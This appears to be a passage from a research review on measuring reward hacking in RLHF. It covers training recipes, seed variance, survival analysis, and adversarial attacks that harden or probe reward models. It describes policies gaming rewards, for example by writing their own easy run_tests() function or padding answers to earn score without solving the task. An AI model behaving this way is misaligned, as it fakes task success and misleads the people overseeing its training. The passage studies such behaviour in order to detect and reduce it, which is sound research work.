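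Robometer's overall accuracy was no warning either. Robometer would score a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because it included many failures that were easy to recognize.

One could blame the gold reward, since it treated opening the wrong drawer as no worse than doing nothing. If it had subtracted as much for a wrong drawer as it added for a success, training against Robometer would have lowered the average by 0.7 points, and training on the simulator's record would have raised it by 12.3. But the tester has to know about the failure to set that penalty. Counting each kind of failure separately avoids having to weigh them against each other, but someone still has to notice each kind.

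*CriticHack* also offers a check that needs no training. The check groups the starting policy's attempts by outcome and tests whether any kind of failure scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. *CriticHack* used it to predict which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. These errors rose from 20% to 69% during training in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

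## Separating the reward model from the training recipe

Time to hacking depends on both the reward model and the training recipe, which consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning algorithm, the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and the KL penalty. If hacking begins at step 200 with one reward model and at step 400 with another, the second may be more robust, or its developers may have used a recipe that changes the trained model more slowly.

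Theoretical results suggest that the recipe matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified kind of policy that wrong scores barely affect training if they fall on answers the starting model almost never gives. The guarantee requires the starting probability of those answers to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one. They also show that an error can help, because a policy may stall on mediocre answers that the starting model gives often, and wrongly low scores for those answers push the policy past them. The same faulty reward model can therefore work well with one starting model and badly with another.

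### SimHack: 325 runs with planted loopholes

Deng and colleagues measured the recipe's influence directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to solve LeetCode programming problems, in 325 runs that covered 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU hours. In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the solution but did not show its code, so the policy could write its own easy version. In the other 20, the loophole was a check that ran only the examples printed in the problem, so the policy could memorize the expected outputs. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the loophole check, so a hack earned as much as a correct solution.

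Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make the onset of hacking earlier, as dated by the majority rule (at least half of programs are hacks). This is probably because the policy finds a rare hack sooner. If 1% of programs are hacks, 16 samples include at least one hack about 15% of the time, and 64 samples about 47% of the time.

The order of the prompts had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues compared four standard orders, such as random or easiest first, with four hand-designed orders that their simulator had predicted would delay hacking. In real runs with the same prompts and the same reward, the hand-designed orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average. They also gave slightly more correct solutions before the onset. Someone who tested two reward models with different prompt orders could easily mistake a near-doubling of the time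 to hacking caused by the order for a difference between the models.

Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This is plausible because the learning algorithm, GRPO, strengthens or weakens each sample according to its reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes 16 programs for one problem, all of which compile, and one is a hack. If the other 15 fail, this calculation gives the hack a value of about 3.9. If eight of the others are correct, the hack and each correct program get only about 0.9.

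Experiments with a much smaller setup support the same conclusion. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training, describes training a 1-billion-parameter policy to write short texts that met a list of visible requirements, with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the policy had to meet every requirement to score at all, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when the visible task was trivially easy, and 58 to 77 when the policy could gradually improve at it. The report gives one figure per condition and no spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

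A higher initial hacking rate can make hacking spread sooner, but other differences between policies can outweigh it, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Prime Intellect trained a policy to write stories about an ancient forest, in runs that differed only in the rewarded word, and found that more frequent words spread faster. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56% of the starting model's stories, reached half of them in 18 steps, while "copper", at 0.31%, took 45. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset, since a policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the halfway mark. Two policies with different hacking rates also differ in other ways, such as how often they solve the problems honestly.

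### How much identical runs differ

Rerunning a recipe with a different random seed also changes the onset, because the policy samples different answers and learns from them. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each with the 4-billion-parameter policy. They repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the other's, with an average error of 23.5%.

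The groups in each pair differed only in their seeds, yet their median onset of hacking differed by nearly a quarter. If two reward models have five runs each, chance alone would produce about a 25% difference in median onset.

*SimHack*, the simulator, predicted the same medians with an error of 11.3%, without using any runs of the recipe it was predicting. It also ranked the eight recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for five real runs. Part of its advantage is that each prediction summarized 100 simulated runs, so most of the random error came from the five real runs that the prediction was compared with.

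The simulator ignores the policy's billions of parameters and tracks three probabilities for each prompt: that the next program will be correct, a hack or neither. It starts from the rates measured in the untrained policy's programs. At each simulated step, it

1. takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step,
2. draws the outcomes of the samples at random from the current probabilities,
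3. raises or lowers the probabilities for all prompts according to those outcomes.

The update works on log odds, so the probabilities always add up to 1. If Δ is the shift in a behavior's log odds since the start of training,

new Δ = Δ + learning-rate factor × (A × Δ + b)

The term A × Δ amplifies or suppresses changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the latest outcomes, including those for other prompts, so a hack learned on one problem can spread to the others. The full version also smooths the updates over time. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct programs, 1% hacks and 79% others. Raising the log odds of hacking by 4 multiplies the weight of hacks by e⁴, or about 55, and raises their share to about 36%.

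Deng and colleagues fitted A and b to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, which took about 133 GPU hours in total. One run of the larger policy took about 49, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces three such runs. But it predicts how one reward behaves under different recipes. To compare two reward models, a tester would need reference runs for each and a detector that could label every answer as a hack or not.

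### Does the lesson carry over to learned reward models?

The SimHack reward was a programmed test with a planted loophole, so applying its lesson to learned reward models is an inference. A program either exploits the loophole or doesn't, and the policy first has to find it by chance. A learned reward model may instead score a response slightly higher for each extra sentence of padding, which the policy can discover immediately. The onset of hacking might then depend less on luck and on the number of samples.

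Evidence from a judge model, which is closer to a learned reward model, suggests that the prompts matter. In Wang and colleagues' CHERRL runs, the policy exploited the bonus for phrases of blessing when the prompts were medical questions but not when they were instruction-following tasks, though each result comes from a single run.

Other effects of the recipe may shrink when the tester measures KL divergence instead of steps. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

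Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a problem that applies directly to learned reward models: slow training can look like robustness. They prove that if a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write, the policy improves very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. The time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to

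1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is measured among answers to the same prompt. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Such a reward model could have a late onset in steps because the policy had hardly moved.

### A protocol for comparing two reward models

The tester can isolate the reward model's effect by fixing the recipe and changing only the reward model. Both sets of runs should use the same starting model, prompts, algorithm, learning rate, samples per prompt, KL penalty and limit on answer length. They should also share a gold reward, a checkpoint schedule and a rule for deciding when hacking begins, which the tester chooses before seeing any results. Because prompt order matters so much, it is safer to test both reward models on each of several orders than on a single order that may happen to suit one of them.

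Using the same KL penalty for two reward models is meaningful only if their scores are on the same scale. Suppose the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 4 points under one reward model and 0.5 under the other. With the same β, the penalty is effectively eight times as heavy for the second, which would delay the onset of hacking. The usual correction, which Bukharin and colleagues also apply, is to rescale each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tester can compute both figures from the starting model's answers, but should measure the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. A reward model whose scores differ mostly between prompts will have a large overall standard deviation even if it barely separates the answers to each prompt, which are what the policy has to choose between. GRPO already divides by the standard deviation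 for each prompt, but the tester still needs to check the balance between reward and KL penalty.

The number of seeds depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, proving a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

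runs per condition ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / difference)²

The standard deviation has to be calculated across independent runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between prompts at one checkpoint, doesn't measure how much results differ from run to run, so it can't justify using a small number of seeds.

In SimHack, the median onsets from two sets of five runs differed by 23.5% on average. If onsets follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation for single runs of roughly 40% of the median. Detecting a 50% difference between two reward models would then take about ten runs for each, and detecting a 25% difference would take about 40 for each. Learned reward models may vary more or less, so the tester should estimate the spread from a few pilot runs.

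With very few seeds, even the spread is uncertain. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning outside language models, found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. A report should therefore list when hacking began in every run, with the KL divergence and gold reward at that point. A high peak in gold reward supports a claim of robustness, while a late onset with little gain in gold reward suggests that training was merely slow.

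A fixed recipe can still favour one of the reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), policies did significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, and even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to help. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting model. Repeating the comparison with a second starting model would show whether the ranking holds, but would take twice the compute.

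### Runs that never hack

Some runs end before hacking begins, so the tester knows only that the onset lies beyond the last step. Statisticians call such observations censored. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, for example, the rewarded word was "Tuesday", and 47.7% of the stories contained it when the run ended at step 100. The report correctly gives the number of steps until half the stories contained the word as "more than 100".

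Suppose a tester trains five policies against each of two reward models for up to 400 steps, and one run crashes at step 250.

| Run | Onset with reward model A | Onset with reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 220 |
| 2 | 240 | 320 |
| 3 | 300 | None by 250 (crashed) |
| 4 | 360 | None by 400 |
| 5 | None by 400 | None by 400 |

Leaving out the runs that never hacked gives an average onset of 270 for both models, although four of A's runs hacked and only two of B's did. Counting the last step of each run that never hacked as its onset gives averages of 296 for A and 318 for B, a difference of only 7%. These averages depend on where the tester sets the limit, as with failed edit searches. They also understate the difference between the models, because the limit cuts short more of the more robust model's runs.

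Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of runs that are still free of hacking after each step. At each onset, it multiplies the current share by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not hack. For reward model B:

- At step 220, one of five runs hacks, so the share falls to 4/5, or 80%.
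- At step 250, one run crashes. The share stays at 80%, but only three runs remain.
- At step 320, one of those three hacks, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%.

The estimate for B stays at 53% until step 400, so its median onset is "more than 400 steps". A's median onset is 300 steps, because its share falls from 60% to 40% at that step. The crashed run counts only up to the step where it crashed.

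A log-rank test compares the two curves. At each onset, it calculates the probability that the hacking run would be one of A's if the reward models were equally robust. Over the six onsets, these probabilities add up to 2.8 expected onsets for A, which had 4. The p-value is about 0.34, so even this apparently clear difference could easily be due to chance.

The method assumes that a run stopped for reasons unrelated to how close it was to hacking. This is usually true of hardware crashes. If an engineer stops a run because the answers are starting to look odd, the assumption fails and the reward model seems more robust than it is.

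Deng and colleagues record runs that haven't hacked by the end as hacking at the final step, which has little effect on their medians as long as most runs hack. But for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, the simulator and the five real runs both had an error of exactly zero, as would happen if no run hacked before the end. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. Both errors are higher than with the recipe included, but the simulator is still more accurate.

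### What the comparison costs

Bukharin and colleagues trained each policy for about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 192 GPU hours. Two reward models with five seeds each would take 1,920 GPU hours. A 50% difference would call for ten seeds each, which raises the total to 3,840, and a second starting model would double that. These figures exclude the gold scores. Runs that have to continue well past the peak may also take longer.

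If training an attacker takes as much compute as one run in the five-seed comparison, attacking both reward models once takes about 384 GPU hours, a fifth of the comparison's total. The actual saving is smaller because attackers also vary with their seeds, so a fair comparison should train several for each reward model. An edit search takes even less compute because it doesn't train a policy.

Many published comparisons use far fewer seeds than these calculations give. Bukharin and colleagues used three in their simulated experiments, which may be enough to detect a very large difference in onset, but not a moderate one.

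### When the reward model changes during training

All of these tests keep the reward model fixed, but in iterated RLHF, developers refit it on fresh preferences between rounds of optimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 training steps. Most results come from eight seeds.

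Retraining made the reward models more robust. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive when the team started each round from the same model. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, but using only the newest ones also prevented the collapse. Fresh answers therefore helped even without more data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some hacking remained after the fourth.

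The policy used to start each round also mattered. When every round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had hacked by the second round did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting instead from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady gains on average, but the seeds with the most severe hacking still did not recover.

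When developers retrain the reward model between rounds, time to hacking describes the whole process rather than a single reward model. The reward model in the fourth round, for example, has learned from answers written by policies that earlier reward models helped train. The result depends on how often developers retrain, how many labels they collect, which old data they keep and where each policy starts. A reward model that would fail after 500 steps may cause no trouble if developers replace it after 300. A successful run therefore doesn't show whether the reward model was robust or was replaced before it could fail.

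According to Wolf and colleagues, RLHF has settled when retraining the reward model on answers from the policy optimized against it would produce the same reward model again. They warn that repeated rounds may not converge steadily to that point, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

A tester can still measure each round's reward model on its own by freezing it and training a policy against it from a common starting model. The version of the experiment that restarts the policy every round does almost exactly this, so its curves can be read as four separate tests under one recipe. When the policy carries over between rounds, the curves mix each reward model's faults with the damage left by earlier ones. Even with such small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 for each seed, and scoring the answers with the gold model took another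 18.

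## Whether surviving attacks predicts a later onset of hacking

Attacking a reward model takes far less computing power than a full set of RLHF runs. If reward models that survive attacks also go longer in training before policies hack them, developers could use attacks to choose between them and skip most of the runs. Researchers can test this by training a reward model to resist an attack, then checking whether hacking begins later when policies train against it.

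### Hardening a reward model with Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues ran this experiment with the pairs their attacker produced. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the resulting pairs, and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the hardened reward model and against an ordinary one. In the version with human preference data, two judge models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the policies on 128 held-out prompts. Policies trained against the hardened reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the ordinary one.

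The paper's introduction gives the figure as three times and says these runs showed no reward hacking. But staying above the starting model only satisfies the break-even rule, and a policy can pass its peak long before it falls back to that level. The team describes 240 steps as three times the number that gave the best result, so the ordinary run peaked at about step 80.

Hardening did much less to improve the best policy a developer could get. In the simulated setup, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, the highest gold reward rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.29% to 83.99%. It rose about 3 points on the harder conversations and fell about 1 point on ordinary chat. A developer who compared the two reward models by accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer the hardened one, which lasted two to three times as long before hacking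 began.

The results by round also suggest a link between surviving attacks and later hacking. Attack success fell with each round of hardening. Policies did best with two rounds, and further rounds brought little gain. This pattern would be expected if the attacker finds the same faults that cut training short.

In the simulated setup, adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The team plotted attack success by round, not by number of pairs, so it is unclear whether the reward models trained on more pairs were also easier to attack. If they were harder to attack, then the extra pairs made them more resistant to attack but less useful for training the policy.

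Some of Adv-RM's benefit may come from more varied training data rather than from repairing particular faults. RRM, an earlier method used for comparison, adds training pairs that set an answer to the prompt against an answer borrowed from a different prompt. When Bukharin and colleagues used such pairs as an attack in the simulated setup, the attack never succeeded, because the reward model already ranked them correctly. Training on them still made RLHF more stable, and the team calls RRM "quite a strong baseline", though Adv-RM's runs were much more stable than RRM's.

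The hardening also tripled the compute required. Training an ordinary reward model and a policy took 224 GPU hours, and the full two-round Adv-RM procedure took 672.

### Better policies, but no onset

Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models hardened with their combined training. Before each run, they rescaled the reward model's scores using the starting model's answers to all the training prompts. They tested two strengths of hardening and two KL penalties.

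KL divergence per token from the starting model was highest for policies trained against the base reward model, lower with medium hardening and lowest with strong hardening. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.02 |
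|---|---|---|
| Medium hardening against base reward model | 46.3% to 42.6% | 46.1% to 39.9% |
| Strong hardening against base reward model | 46.5% to 42.5% | 45.8% to 38.9% |
| Medium hardening against starting model | 57.5% to 38.4% | 55.4% to 37.4% |
| Base reward model against starting model | 55.5% to 39.2% | 52.5% to 40.3% |

The hardened reward models produced better policies by a modest but statistically significant margin. Medium and strong hardening did not differ significantly from each other.

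These runs cannot show that hardening delays hacking, because the team did not identify when hacking began in any of them. Every policy in the table beat the starting model, including those trained against the base reward model, so by the break-even rule none had started to hack. The base reward model's policy also did better with the weaker penalty, which suggests that extra optimization was still helping it. The runs may have stopped before the difference in robustness had its full effect.

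Lower KL divergence is also ambiguous, because it can result from slow training as well as from robustness. Slow training doesn't explain the results well here, because the policies that moved less were also better. Holding a policy back did not have the same effect, since doubling the penalty made the base reward model's policy worse.

The experiment also does not pair an attack score with a policy result for the same reward model. The team measured attack success on reward models with 3 billion parameters, but the policy comparisons above used reward models with 8 billion, trained with settings tuned on the smaller ones. The larger models probably resist attacks in a similar way.

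reWordBench tested its paraphrase-trained reward model in a milder way, by sampling 64 answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. In a second version, it fine-tuned the starting model on answers chosen this way. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the results beat those from a conventionally trained reward model in up to 59% of cases.

Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and neither version involves a reinforcement learning run, so there was no onset of hacking to measure. The same Llama model also wrote the paraphrases used in training, which might have slightly biased the comparison. The result is interesting mainly because Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave the least protection against edit searches. Training that does little against attacks can apparently still improve the answers that a reward model selects.

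### Accuracy and policy quality across many reward models

Hardening experiments compare a few versions of one reward model. A more general test would score many different reward models on how well they survive attacks, train a policy against each, and see whether the rankings match. Researchers have done this with ordinary accuracy instead of attack survival, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

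Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each policy's success as

(gain in gold reward from training on the proxy) / (gain in gold reward from training on the gold model)

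If training on the proxy adds 0.6 and training on the gold model adds 1.0, the ratio is 0.6. Across the combinations, the rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The team also worked out what accuracy would predict if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose true quality and noise both follow bell curves, and s is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. Then s is also the share of any gain in score that is real. The team calculated its relationship to accuracy numerically, but it has an exact form:

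accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

With equal amounts of quality and noise, s is 0.5 and accuracy is 75%. At 90% accuracy, s is about 0.90. If this description were complete, accuracy would determine how a reward model behaves under optimization, and the gold reward would never fall.

The experiments did not follow this curve. When the gold model was a reward model trained on unflipped labels, best-of-n caused almost no decline in gold reward. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first setup. Hacking depends on whether a reward model's errors lie among the answers that optimization favours, and accuracy measures only how many errors it makes on a fixed set of answers.

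How well accuracy predicted policy quality depended on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, it predicted best when the chosen answers came from near the top of the gold model's ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-n, it predicted best when the chosen answers were middling and the rejected ones were poor. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes harder, so the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

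*RewardBench 2* found a similar difference between the two methods on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, its benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 answers. The scores predicted less when its team trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Among those that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Among those built on a different base model, even top scorers often failed to improve the policy.

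A test that ignores the policy cannot predict that last effect. Attacks have the same limit, because an attack success rate measures only the reward model, while the onset of hacking depends on both the reward model and the policy.

However, the apparent tie among the better reward models is little evidence about time to hacking, because the team reported each reward model's best checkpoint across several training settings. A fragile reward model whose policy peaks at step 100 would look the same as a robust one whose policy peaks at step 500 if the peaks were equally high. Adv-RM, for example, kept training useful for much longer but barely changed the best policy.

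*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores agree better with policy quality than those of earlier benchmarks for personalized answers, for both best-of-n and PPO. It judges the trained policies by the same sort of personal requirements that separate the answers in its test pairs, so part of the agreement comes from this shared standard.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full RLHF run the gold standard for evaluating a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. To find which cheaper metrics came closest to it, they trained policies and collected votes on them from people on a public comparison platform. They measured how much people liked the finished policy, which again is different from how long training could have continued.

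### Which test pairs track overoptimization

The closest existing study to this question is *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), which examines what kinds of test pairs predict how well a reward model holds up under optimization. An earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), found that RewardBench scores were only weakly related to policy results in mathematics. Scores on a new benchmark that compared each correct solution with many incorrect ones were much more strongly related to those results.

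For the 2025 study, the team took 14 public reward models used in mathematics and measured each one's overoptimization with best-of-n. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, which required more than 500,000 scores per reward model. The gold reward was either a strong reward model or simply whether the final answer was correct. They fitted a curve to the proxy reward and another to the gold reward, using the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, and calculated

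γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve)

A γ of 0 means that proxy and gold reward rise together. Suppose, with both rewards on one scale, that the gold curve is d(0.5 − 0.1d) and the proxy curve is d(0.5 − 0.05d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Up to 1,024 samples, the area under the gold curve is about 1.00 and the area between the curves is about 0.24, so γ is about 0.24. But the gold curve peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, and 1,024 samples reach only 5.93, so γ is clearly positive before gold reward has begun to fall. γ measures how far the two rewards separate, and a tester cannot use it to tell when hacking begins.

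It did predict policy quality fairly well. Across reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the results of PPO.

The team then tried 16 designs for a test that needs little compute and calculated how much of the variance in γ each one explained (r²). The table shows a selection of them. The gold reward is the correctness of the final answer. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores every chosen solution above every rejected one.

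| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | r², mathematics policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One written by a person | One from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The person's solution, expanded by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The same | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
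| The same | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design RewardBench uses for mathematics, and scores on it predict overoptimization poorly (r² = 0.25). The chosen solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, while the rejected ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could often pick the chosen solution by its length. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, most of the length difference disappeared and r² rose to 0.82.

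Variety among the rejected solutions mattered as much. Three wrong solutions from different models gave an r² of 0.92, while three stylistic versions of one wrong solution gave 0.21. Tests that only reword a few answers may therefore mislead, because a reward model's reaction to style only weakly predicted how it would perform on a large sample of real attempts.

The last design needs six scores per problem, or about 3,000 in all, instead of more than 500,000. A small test can therefore stand in for a much larger measurement, at least when the optimization is best-of-n and the subject is mathematics. But the wrong answers in these test pairs were mistakes made by ordinary models, not the products of an attack, which makes them similar to the answers best-of-n chooses from.

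Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The difference may be noise, because with 14 reward models the 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.83 runs from about 0.54 to 0.94. Either way, their more cautious advice still holds that a test tuned to one optimization method may not carry over to another.

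In a smaller check of nine reward models on code and safety, the new design again agreed better with best-of-n results than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results, so choosing the highest-scoring model would have been worse than choosing at random.

### Three levels of pressure on the same reward models

Tiwari and colleagues are among the few who have applied both attacks and policy training to the same reward models. They tested their process reward models with fixed edits, then optimized tokens, then reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in score after rephrasing, the average score of eight held-out flawed solutions before and after adding 100 optimized tokens, and the result of training a policy.

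| Reward model | Rephrasing | Optimized tokens | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Not tested | 0.305 to 0.924 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | −0.02 | 0.320 to 0.377 | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.01 | 0.287 to 0.245 | Reward of 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Only two of the reward models went through both the token attack and policy training. The small Skywork model failed both. The Qwen model resisted the attack but failed in training, so anyone using the attack to choose between them would have picked the model that failed more extremely in training.

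Two reward models are too few to establish a general pattern. The comparison is also uneven, because the tokens came after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen. The policy solved almost none of the problems to begin with, so there is no onset to compare.

The case does show how an attack can miss a fault that training exposes. The token attack could only add to a full solution, while the policy could leave out the mathematics. An attacker that writes whole answers, as Adv-RM's does, might have found the same trick.

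The first stage also included edits that should lower the score, and these were more informative than rephrasing. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. According to the paper's text, the Skywork model penalized solutions to the wrong question and the Qwen model mostly did not, but the paper's averages show a larger fall for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20). Either way, neither model reliably detected whether a solution answered the question, and the policy trained against the Qwen model eventually gave the same reply to every question.

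### Why the two measures can disagree

Surviving attacks might not predict a later onset of hacking, because attacks and training could expose different faults in the reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately over-trained ordinary policies, human judges counted only about a fifth of the resulting pairs as successful attacks. That share would probably be much higher if over-training mostly led policies to the faults that Adv-RM exploits.

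But the low share may only mean that ordinary hacking is milder than an attack, so it doesn't prove that the underlying faults are different. Many over-trained answers were still good, and when the judges marked two answers as similar in quality, the pair did not count as a success.

In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues find that reward hacking mostly exploits features of readable text that tend to go with high scores, whereas their own attack produces gibberish. Whether a policy ever finds a fault exposed by gibberish depends on how likely the starting model is to write such text. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step samples 76,800 answers. If the starting model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, the policy will sample it dozens of times. If the chance is one in 100 million, the policy has less than a 0.1% chance of ever sampling it, unless training leads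 there gradually through text that also scores well. An attack success rate counts both exploits equally.

An attack that nearly always succeeds, as Adv-RM's did, also can't be used to rank reward models, which might differ greatly in how long a policy can train against them before hacking starts.

Finally, because the onset of hacking depends on the training recipe and the result of an attack does not, attack results could at most predict the order in which reward models would fail under a given recipe. Even that order may change with a different starting model.

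### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments measures both attack resistance and time to hacking across a large set of reward models. A decisive test would attack many reward models with the same budget, train policies against each one with the same recipe, and calculate the correlation between attack resistance and time to hacking.

The ten reward models of Wen and colleagues are a starting point because they and the policy all share a base model, but they differ only in the fraction of flipped labels. A better set would also vary the amount and source of the preference data, the size of the reward model, and the type and strength of any hardening. Hardened models need to be tested on at least one attack that they did not train on. Otherwise, a model that has only memorized the tricks an attack uses most would look robust.

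The tester should also record held-out accuracy. If more accurate reward models both resist attacks better and take longer to be hacked, attack resistance will correlate with time to hacking even if the attack results add no information beyond accuracy. It is therefore more useful to compare reward models of similar accuracy, like the two in the Adv-RM experiment.

If one judge model supplies the gold reward used to decide both whether an attack has succeeded and when hacking has begun, its systematic errors will affect both measures and can make them agree more closely than they should. Using a different judge for each measure, and having people check a sample of the judgments, would reduce this problem.

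To estimate a correlation from a fixed number of policy runs, it is better to test more reward models than to run more seeds on each, even though onsets vary a good deal between identical runs. Suppose the true correlation between attack resistance and onset is 0.7, true onsets vary between reward models with a standard deviation of 60% of the average, and random seeds add variation with a standard deviation of 40% of the average. The table compares three ways to divide 40 policy runs, using the standard approximation for testing a correlation at the 5% level. The compute totals assume 192 GPU hours for each policy run and another 192 for one trained attacker per reward model, as in the Adv-RM experiments.

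| Reward models | Seeds for each | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.67 | 44% | 9,216 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.63 | 87% | 11,520 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.58 | 98% | 15,360 |

With eight reward models, the test would miss a strong relationship more than half the time. With twenty models and two seeds each, it would probably detect the relationship, using 25% more compute. The compute figure excludes training the reward models and scoring the answers. Both estimates assume that every run continues until hacking begins, and runs that stop earlier would lower the chance of detecting the relationship.

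The tester should also include several kinds of attack, because some may predict the onset of hacking better than others. Fixed rewrites, edit searches and trained attackers each produce different answers. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fourth test made of ordinary wrong answers from many models. If that simple test predicted the onset as well as the attacks did, developers would have little reason to run attacks for this purpose.
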